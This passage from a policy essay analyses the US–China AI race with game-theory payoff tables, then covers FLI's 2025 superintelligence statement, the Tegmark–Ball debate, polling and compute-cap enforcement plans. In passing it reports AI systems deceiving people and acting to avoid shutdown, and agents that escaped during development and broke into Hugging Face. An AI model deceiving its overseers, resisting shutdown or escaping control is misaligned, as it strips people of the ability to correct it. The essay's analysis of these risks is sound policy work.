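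So a company needs its rivals to stop too, while each government would stop its own companies for selfish reasons. But Tegmark also said in the same answer that the winner would "ruin it for everyone". If so, Beijing cannot protect its power just by stopping Chinese companies, because an American AGI would take that power as well. Governments would then need their rivals to stop too, much as companies do.

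### An example with numbers

In this illustration, which uses made-up values, two powers each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Controlling it is worth V = 10 to the winner, and the beaten side loses 10. With probability p, the winner loses control and each side loses X = 100. If both race, each is equally likely to arrive first, and if both hold back, each gets 0.

If the rival holds back, racing pays

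(1 − p)V − pX

which is positive only when p is below V/(V + X) = 10/110, or about 9%. If both race, the chances of winning and of being beaten cancel out, which leaves −pX. A power that holds back while its rival races gets −(1 − p)V − pX, because it is either beaten or caught in the disaster.

The table gives one power's payoff. In the last two columns, p is lower when only one side races.

| | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 20% if both race, 10% if one does | p = 20% if both race, 5% if one does |
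|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival holds back | +4.5 | −12 | −1 | +4.5 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −14.5 | −28 | −19 | −14.5 |

At p = 5%, each power does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −5, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

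At p = 20%, mutual restraint is stable, since a power that abandoned it would get −12 instead of 0. But if the rival races, racing is still better than holding back, with a payoff of −20 instead of −28. The risk of disaster exists either way, and holding back only adds the risk of being beaten. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

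We can work out how confident it has to be. Compared with holding back, racing always gains a power (1 − p)V, and it costs pX only if the rival would otherwise have held back. So holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival will hold back is above

(1 − p)V / pX

The trust that the two sides need in each other falls as the danger grows, from 90% at p = 10% to 40% at p = 20% and 10% at p = 50%.

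The two governments also have to agree about the danger. If one thinks p is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%, the first will race. The second will expect this and race too, even though it is more frightened. So convincing only one government would not be enough for Tegmark.

The 9% threshold depends on how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is. For somebody who thinks losing control is a hundred times as bad as winning is good, X is 1,000 and the threshold falls to about 1%. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate of the risk was 10%, which is well above 1% but only just above 9%. The survey did not ask about the winner of a race.

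Winning may also be worth less than governments imagine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. It also cites others who expect spies to make any lead brief. If countries have less to gain by winning, the threshold is lower and restraint is easier.

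The same paper identifies a risk of war, which the example leaves out. A race would speed up the automation of weapons, leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and make each side fear that the other was about to pull ahead. If war were likely only when both sides raced, and the expected loss from it was more than 8 for each, then at p = 20% each side would do better to hold back even if the other raced.

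#### If one side's restraint lowers the risk

One racer may be safer than two, because a power with no close rival can take its time. Suppose p is 20% when both race and 10% when only one does. If its rival races, a power now loses 19 by holding back and 20 by racing. If its rival holds back, it loses nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. So each power does slightly better by holding back, whatever the other does. This is the situation Tegmark described in Lisbon, in which neither government needs assurance about what the other will do.

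But if p falls to 5% with a single racer, racing alone is worth +4.5 again. Each side then prefers to race while the other holds back, as in the game of chicken. When p is 20% with two racers, Tegmark's claim about governments holds only if p with one racer is between about 9% and 11%. His claim is far more secure if the danger is very high, because when p is 50% with two racers, the range widens to about 9% to 44%.

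### What published models add

The best-known formal model of the race is in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021) restates and extends. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

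When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can keep its safety level as high as its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake it. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With the same lead and e = 0.2, its safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

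Tegmark's remark about alien minds is an argument for lower enmity. Someone who would much rather lose to China than to a machine has low enmity, and in the model a race between such people is safer. But his opponents can cite the model too, because a longer lead also makes the race safer.

Some models of the race assume that a reckless developer harms itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety moves faster but may lose its gains in a disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), other people may discover that a developer was reckless and refuse to use its product. Both assumptions suit companies that sell ordinary software, and both give a developer a reason to be careful. But loss of control would also harm everyone who had been careful, so these models probably understate the difficulty that worries Tegmark.

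Fudenberg, who works at MIT, and Koh, who is at Columbia, let two companies adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk as long as the more capable company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and the risk does not fall as they go further beyond it. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

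- When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither company gains by changing its behaviour) and lasting joint restraint is not.
- When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In their model, two equally matched companies profit more from pacing than from racing when the rate of disaster exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow if both companies advance at full speed. If profits would grow 20% a year at full speed and safety research moves at half that speed, pacing is more profitable when the disaster rate is above 10% a year.

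The low and intermediate cases match the example at p = 5% and p = 20%. The high-risk case has no counterpart when p is fixed, because racing is then always the best reply to racing. In the economists' model, however, a company with a lead can reduce the risk by itself. If it pauses, the frontier stays where it is until the rival catches up, and safety research advances in the meantime. If the model applies to countries, as Fudenberg and Koh think it might, the United States could have a selfish reason to pause, but only while it is ahead.

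### The objections

#### Nobody knows the risk

Everything above depends on p, which is in effect Tegmark's Compton constant, and nobody can measure it. That uncertainty doesn't justify treating p as zero. In the example, a government that thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 35% should act as if it were 20%. In practice, though, a government that wants to race can choose an estimate low enough to justify racing.

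#### Cheating is hard to detect

Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes pacing harder to sustain. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, teams that know more about each other run greater risks, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions. But each team chooses its level of safety only once. Governments can respond to what they see, so the newer model is probably the better guide to a treaty.

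The campaigners respond by proposing to monitor chips and data centres. They can also use the suicide race argument to reply that cheating would harm the cheater. At p = 20%, a power that secretly raced alone would get a payoff of −12. If both sides believed this, they would need monitoring mainly for reassurance, but if either thought p was 5%, it would expect to gain by cheating, and monitoring would be needed to prevent that.

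#### A lead may buy safety

Some people accept that superintelligence is dangerous and conclude that the most careful country should build it first. With a long enough lead, that country could slow down near the dangerous point and use the spare time for safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply with a simple model from Joe Carlsmith. In this model, an AI developer is safe as long as its capability stays below the level it can handle safely. It has to stop as it nears that level, and competition makes stopping harder. Racing also gives researchers less time with systems at each level of capability, so they know less about safety when the next level arrives.

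This is a good reply to people who want to gain a lead by racing, but a weaker one to people who already have a lead and would actually use it to work on safety. The size of the lead also matters, because a leader who is only slightly ahead has little time for that work. In 2023 Harvard International Review put Chinese language models one to three years behind American ones. In 2026 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the United States still had an advantage but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

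#### China may not believe it

Tegmark's argument about Beijing's love of power works only if Beijing expects to lose control of AGI. A government used to controlling its companies may expect to control their AI as well.

Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they advise the United States not to provoke it into starting. A country can start a race because it fears losing to a rival that isn't racing. Harvard International Review gives a precedent from the late 1950s, when American officials built up their missiles because they feared that the Soviet Union had more, although the United States was ahead.

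China's apparent restraint is still weak evidence for Tegmark's view. Beijing may be holding back because it fears losing control, but it may also lack the chips or doubt that superintelligence is close. In either of the last two cases, it could start racing as soon as it had more chips or changed its mind.

### What do Washington and Beijing seem to believe?

Evidence on this came in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

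The American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is little evidence that the talks concern superintelligence, because Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported.

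The proposed agenda gives Tegmark more support. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In November he said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that they should ensure AI "remains under human control", in the words of the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

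So both governments accept that AI could escape control, and both have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from others, which resembles the worry about North Korea that Tegmark expected them to share. But neither agreed to slow down. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

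Tegmark had expected national safety standards to come before talks, but in at least one respect the talks came before the standards. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. A warning channel could help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would do little about an irreversible loss of control.

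After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position is consistent with Tegmark's argument, but it would also suit any country that was behind and wanted the country ahead to slow down.

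American officials mostly talk about AI as an ordinary arms race. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said that "we must stay ahead", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. Trump did say that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Taken at face value, these statements assume that the winner keeps control, which means a low p, although a government that privately feared losing control might still boast about its lead in public.

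McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. In the example, the two sides could go further without trusting each other more if both became convinced that the danger was much greater. If both put p at 50%, each would need only a 10% chance that the other would hold back. The break-in at Hugging Face has not convinced them of that.

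## What does the 2025 statement demand, and what objections did it meet?

In its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes a one-sentence demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in force until the public has given its strong "buy-in" and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". In the preamble, FLI welcomes AI tools, notes that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and lists what people fear from it, from economic obsolescence to extinction. FLI's stated purpose is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush, which means that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it too. An official who privately worries about superintelligence may speak up only after seeing that others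 share the worry.

Before the prohibition could be lifted, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence will be developed safely, not only that it could be. A safe method that some companies might ignore would therefore not be enough. The word "controllably" adds a separate requirement. Anthony Aguirre thinks a superintelligence might treat people well even if nobody could overrule it, but such a system would not meet this requirement. FLI does not say how broad the scientific consensus or how strong the public buy-in must be.

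### How does it differ from the 2023 letter?

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | No fixed term |
| What would end it | The letter sets no condition | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Who should act | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories did not | Nobody named |
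| Who would have had to stop at once | OpenAI, and any rival about to overtake it | Probably nobody |

In 2023 FLI set its limit just above the capability of a product that anyone could buy. In 2025 it set the limit at superintelligence, which did not exist, so companies could have kept training larger models for some time without reaching it. This made the statement easier to sign but harder to test. In 2023 everyone could see within weeks that no laboratory had paused, but nobody can yet be caught breaking a prohibition on superintelligence.

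FLI names no addressee, but only governments can impose a prohibition. That fits Tegmark's view that companies cannot stop by themselves.

### Is it a ban?

Stuart Russell, who signed both documents, said the 2025 statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for proper safeguards, since the people developing superintelligence themselves see a significant risk that it will drive humanity extinct. His comment appears in FLI's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*. FLI's website now dates the press release March 2026, although FLI released the statement on 22 October 2025.

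Under Russell's reading, developers would have to persuade scientists that superintelligence is safe. At present, the burden of proof falls on people who fear it, who have to persuade governments that it is dangerous. Companies already have to show that a new medicine is safe enough before they can sell it, and people don't generally call that a ban on medicine.

This fits the condition about scientific consensus much better than the one about public buy-in. A drug regulator does not ask whether the public wants another treatment for high blood pressure. But the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and most people still refused it. FLI has also used the word Russell rejects, "ban", in the headline of its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

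### Who signed?

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell were at the head of the list of signatories. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing, and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, also signed. Wozniak had signed the 2023 letter too.

The signatories' political range was new. Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters. (FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher, as the article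 discloses.) The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The signatories had different reasons for signing. Tegmark, who talked to many of them, has said that Mullen treated loss of control as a threat to national security, regardless of who or what overthrew the government. Bannon worried about workers who would depend on handouts once machines had made them obsolete. Some of the religious leaders objected to what they saw as an attempt to build a new god. A coalition like this can show politicians that the subject is safe to raise, but its members might not agree on a particular bill.

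Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, according to FLI's newsletter, but it doesn't give their number or jobs. The heads of those companies, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg, apparently did not. FLI's press release and newsletter don't mention them, and FLI is unlikely to have left out such prominent names. Nor do they mention Elon Musk, the most famous signatory of FLI's 2023 letter. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which required nothing of their companies.

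FLI did get signatures from Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, and Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast episode from late 2025, points out that Zhipu's chief executive signed. His signature is weak evidence against the claim that Chinese developers would ignore the danger, though it is not evidence that his company would stop.

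### How many people signed?

On the day of release, Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) counted hundreds of public figures among the signatories, and by that evening FLI claimed more than 15,000 signatures. By the end of October the statement had "almost 65,000", although the newsletter's headline gave the figure as "over 65,000".

By the summer of 2026, the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute's index of open letters showed 134,015. The institute doesn't explain the gap. The lower figure is only slightly above the October total, so it may be an old stored value, as seems to have happened with the 2023 letter. The higher figure is the best available and is about four times the number who signed in 2023.

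Some of the signatures, 5,000 according to the statement's website, come from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post (plex, 2025), suggests that Ekō checks them less thoroughly. FLI had good reason to check signatures after fake ones appeared in 2023 under the names of Altman and Xi Jinping. It says it verifies every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has its staff review each one.

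Sources also differ on how many Nobel laureates signed. FLI's press release says five and its newsletter, about a week later, says eight, presumably because more had signed. The press release's five were Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Beatrice Fihn. Fihn directed the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Peace Prize, but the prize went to the organisation, so a strict count at release would have been four.

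### Does the public want a prohibition?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a poll alongside the statement. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports as its main result that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible, which FLI describes as support for the status quo.

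The 64% combines the 30% of respondents who said "never" with the 34% who said only after confirmation that people can control the technology and make it safe. The first group goes further than the statement, since no scientific consensus would satisfy them.

Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which is an overstatement. The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), classifies 16% of adults as "bought in" to development under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous. Some people in both groups would presumably not mind a race, even if they did not choose the fastest option.

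The wording may also have helped FLI. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But they also read about enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, and 67% accepted that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it. FLI emphasises that better-informed people were more cautious. Of those who scored highly on a test of AI knowledge, 72% opposed development under current conditions, against 49% of those with low scores. But the test asked what AI can already do, and the right answers included deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down. Knowing this gives people a reason to worry, but people who were already worried would also be more likely to guess it. People who called themselves experts were more favourable to the technology.

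A bigger problem is that respondents could support incompatible policies. In the same poll, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause, so many must have backed both.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that works on AI regulation, avoided this by making people choose. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, for *The AI Safety Majority*, which it published in June 2026.

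| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |

The last result is very close to FLI's 64%. Americans seem to prefer a ban to nothing, but most of them switch to compulsory standards when given that option.

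Neither organisation is neutral. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans. Neither survey asked about superintelligence. Wording also affects support for a pause. When Rethink Priorities used more neutral phrasing than YouGov in April 2023, it found 51% support instead of about 60%.

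There is strong evidence that the public supports safety rules, and it comes from pollsters with different interests. Support for prohibition is weaker and depends on which alternative a poll offers. These figures suggest that the public's views are closer to Russell's reading of the statement than to a "ban". The statement's condition of strong public buy-in is unmet in every poll.

### Can a law define superintelligence?

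The fullest public argument about the statement is *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates dated 21 November. Tegmark debated Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball had been an adviser in Trump's White House, where he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan. The host, Liron Shapira, published a full transcript.

Ball's main objection was that "superintelligence" is too vague to outlaw. A ban would need a legal definition, and he expected any definition to cover systems that people would want. He imagined a future GPT-7 that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up several sciences and surpassed every human at law and programming. He thought such a system would probably exist by about 2030, and he saw nothing inherently dangerous in it.

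Read literally, the statement would not cover this GPT-7, which beats everyone at some tasks but not at essentially all of them. But FLI's own press release uses a looser definition, under which a superintelligence only has to outperform humans at "most cognitive tasks". Ball's system might well do that, so a law that copied the press release's wording could ban the system he wants.

Tegmark replied that FLI had left the statement vague on purpose. He said people agreed that child pornography should be illegal before anyone had settled the age limit or defined pornography, and that their agreement gave experts a reason to work out the details. He also argued that a law could leave out superintelligence and instead list outcomes that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the US government or help for terrorists making biological weapons. Companies would then have to convince independent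 experts that their systems would not cause these outcomes.

Ball doubted that this could work. The Federal Aviation Administration checks many positive claims about an aircraft's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the aircraft will never crash. Nobody has a comparable list of claims to check for a machine that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that a nuclear reactor company has to calculate that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely, but may choose any design that meets the limit.

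The reactor example is reasonable, but it depends on engineers being able to do the calculation. Nobody can yet do it for superintelligence, as the attempts to estimate a Compton constant show. Tegmark's law would be easy to write, but no true superintelligence could satisfy it for now, so it would prohibit superintelligence in practice without defining it. The law would still need a rule for which systems experts must review. Tegmark suggested any system that plausible experts think could cause harm, which might include many ordinary models.

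### Who decides that scientists agree?

FLI doesn't say who would judge whether its conditions have been met, which matters because AI researchers disagree widely. The AI Impacts respondents split almost evenly over whether the chance of disaster was at least 10%. A small group of pessimists could keep the prohibition in place forever if "broad consensus" means nearly everybody. If a majority is enough, Yann LeCun's side might one day meet the condition without having solved the control problem.

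In the debate, Tegmark wanted independent scientists with no money at stake to make such decisions, as they do for medicines. FLI's respondents had similar views. When they were asked who should decide about advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and technology companies fourth.

Ball worried more about what the judges would be allowed to consider. He said he would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not fear the result, since the vote would be nine to nothing for release. A panel of union representatives and other interested parties, however, could block a system that was good for the world if it were asked whether the model might eliminate jobs, he said.

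Tegmark said he "totally" agreed this could happen. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. But the statement also requires public buy-in, which people may withhold for any reason, including concern about jobs. Ball's objection is therefore stronger against FLI's text than against the regulator Tegmark described on the podcast.

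### Can anyone show safety without building it?

Ball thought that researchers could not find out by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe, and would have to build it, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. If the law forbade that until they had shown it to be safe, he argued, they could never show it. He said in an exchange on social media that he objected to the "until proven safe" clause and would have kept quiet about a statement that simply read "never". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed that FLI added the clause as a concession to people like Ball.

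Drug companies deal with this problem by testing a drug on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers, so that a failure at any stage harms a limited number of people. Tegmark made a similar comparison with research on dangerous viruses, which biologists may do only in special laboratories and with prior approval.

The comparison helps Tegmark with weaker AI systems, which researchers could keep studying under any reading of the statement. It fails for superintelligence because the risk of a trial can't be limited to a few volunteers if the system escapes. Researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems or rely on mathematical proof, and Tegmark's own work with Steve Omohundro shows that such proofs are far off. Ball is right that the safety condition may be impossible to meet for a long time, but for someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, this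 is a reason to keep the prohibition.

### Would a ban give governments too much power?

Ball predicted that if the law made an exception for the research, only a "specially sanctioned group", perhaps a global cartel of governments, would be allowed to build the most powerful technology in the world. He worried more about tyranny than about losing to China. He thought licensing would make it more likely that a few people would control the decisive tool of violence, a middle class would live off its legal privileges, and everyone else would have very little say.

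The danger of a monopoly on superintelligence is real, but it comes from the exception. A prohibition that also bound governments would not create a monopoly, because nobody would have superintelligence. Enforcing it would still require inspectors with considerable powers. This puts the campaigners in a difficult position, because Ball can say that the safety condition is impossible to meet without an exception and that an exception creates a monopoly.

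Tegmark's drug-style regulator avoids part of this, since many companies could apply for approval under the same rules. He also thinks a lack of rules could concentrate power. He said that people like the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders saw dependence on handouts from AI companies as an unprecedented transfer of power to a "tiny clique in San Francisco". In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball also worried about the imbalances of power that would follow if AI companies reached market values of $50 trillion.

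### What would people give up?

Ball expected a preventive regulator to "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities", and his example was the Food and Drug Administration itself. He argued that its trial system is based on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone, so companies test a drug on a large population and report the average result. Scientists now know that cancer differs from person to person and needs personal treatment, but the old system is hard to change because many people earn their living from it. He feared that an AI regulator would likewise lock today's assumptions into law.

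Tegmark replied that tool AI would bring most of the benefits. He believes self-driving cars alone could soon save more than a million lives a year. He would rather have safe superintelligence in 20 years than an unsafe version in three, with controllable tools in the meantime. He also expects standards to produce innovation. He estimates that leading AI companies spend around 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies, whose profits depend on passing trials.

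How much people would lose under the prohibition depends on how regulators treat systems like Ball's GPT-7. If a regulator treated it as a tool, people would lose little for years. If the regulator banned it as a precaution, people would lose the mathematics and the medicine, and some patients would die waiting. The statement does not settle which would happen.

Tegmark weakened his case by misstating his main historical example. He said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. There were roughly 10,000 cases worldwide, with the most in West Germany. The United States had few because the FDA refused to approve the drug at the time. The correct history supports his argument better, since a regulator prevented a disaster by asking for more evidence.

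### Where did the two debaters really disagree?

Ball and Tegmark agreed on a good deal. Ball accepted that lawsuits, his preferred remedy for most harms, do not work for the largest ones. A company whose model started a pandemic could not pay $100 trillion in damages, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to compensate. He was open to asking laboratories for guarantees about their models. For biological risks he preferred rules at physical bottlenecks, such as making firms that synthesise DNA screen their orders, and he had worked on such rules in government. In his closing remarks he complained that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. The complaint was fair, because Tegmark mostly defended a licensing system, usually one that applied when a company wanted to launch a product. The statement covers development, which comes before launch. The agents that broke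 into Hugging Face escaped during development.

The main disagreement was about probability. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments keep regulating AI as little as they do now. The estimates are for slightly different outcomes, but they are too far apart for that to matter much, and each man's policy is a sensible response to his own estimate.

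Neither number deserves much confidence. According to the Cognitive Revolution, Ball later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark cited his group's work on the Compton constant, and said that control failed 92% of the time in its most optimistic scenario. But the odds for a real superintelligence cannot be inferred from the group's simulated games.

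Timing is a better ground for judging between them. Ball would wait for harm and then write standards from experience, which he expected to take a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether this might be after superintelligence arrived, Ball said "Maybe. Yes." He also told Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. His approach has worked for cars and computers, where people survived the early mistakes. It works for superintelligence only if he is right that those early mistakes will be survivable too, and he offered little evidence for that beyond society's record of adapting to new technology.

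### What did other researchers say?

LeCun doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* mentioned it alongside his recent accusation that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it, but LeCun was criticizing Amodei, not the statement. He would probably reject the statement, because in 2023 he opposed regulation of research and development. But if he is right that current language models are a dead end, it would be years before the prohibition held the industry back.

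Some signatories also had doubts. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, signed because he opposes a rush to superintelligence, especially through AI that improves itself. But he dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI and thinks patients should have the right to try unproven medicines. Campaigners keep returning to the FDA, which he took as support for Ball's view that the petition will be hard to turn into policy.

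### Why are safety researchers divided?

People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic have long disagreed about whether to make AGI safe or to stop anyone from building it. Those who want to make it safe expect somebody to build it regardless, so they want careful people leading the development and studying each new system as it appears. Many of them work at the leading laboratories. Those who want to stop it think this work helps bring the danger closer, and that a company that depends on selling stronger systems will not stop in time.

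FLI left AGI out of the statement, which let both people working on AGI and people opposed to it sign. An Anthropic researcher who is trying to make AGI safe can support a prohibition on superintelligence without opposing her own job. Tegmark also objects to AGI, so the statement covers less than he wants. Nate Soares, who thinks building superintelligence would kill everyone, signed although he would have worded the statement differently.

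The compromise permits AGI but forbids superintelligence, and there may be little time between the two if AGI can do AI research, or if a company can turn it into superintelligence just by adding hardware and running many copies. Some signatories complained about this and wanted the prohibition to start at AGI. LeCun's followers would not expect such a jump, and Bryson Gillette found that few Americans think expert-level AI will quickly lead to superhuman AI.

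In the press release, signatories also differed over whether superintelligence should be a goal at all. Bengio described what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which treats it as a goal. The actor Stephen Fry said there was no need to reach for it, and Moore called its creation immoral and completely unnecessary. Scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe would therefore resolve Bengio's objection but not Moore's.

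People can support slowing AI development without wanting to stop it. After employees of AI companies signed a letter about a possible slowdown in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later, with outside support. This is close to what the make-it-safe camp has always wanted, and it leaves the decision about when to stop largely with the people still building AI.

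## How could a prohibition on superintelligence be enforced?

In its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a prohibition without naming a law, an inspector or a penalty. Two detailed plans propose ways to enforce one. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, published *Keep the Future Human* seven months before the statement, as his own view rather than FLI's official position. Researchers at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty a month after the statement. Both plans would limit compute, but Aguirre's would allow a thousand times as much for training as the treaty would.

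### Aguirre's plan

Aguirre would start by having developers report every model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The training total would include data preparation and later fine-tuning. For a small model trained on a large one's output, it would also include the compute used to train the large one. Otherwise a company could train a giant model, copy its abilities into a small one and report only the small one.

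He would then impose two caps. Nobody could put more than 10²⁷ FLOP into a model, which is about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4 and more than anyone had used by March 2025. And no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the combined speed of roughly 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips the field uses as a unit of computing power. The speed cap matters because a permitted model could still outpace people if a company ran many copies together. Under Aguirre's definition, copies working on the same problem would count together toward this cap, but conversations with separate users should not.

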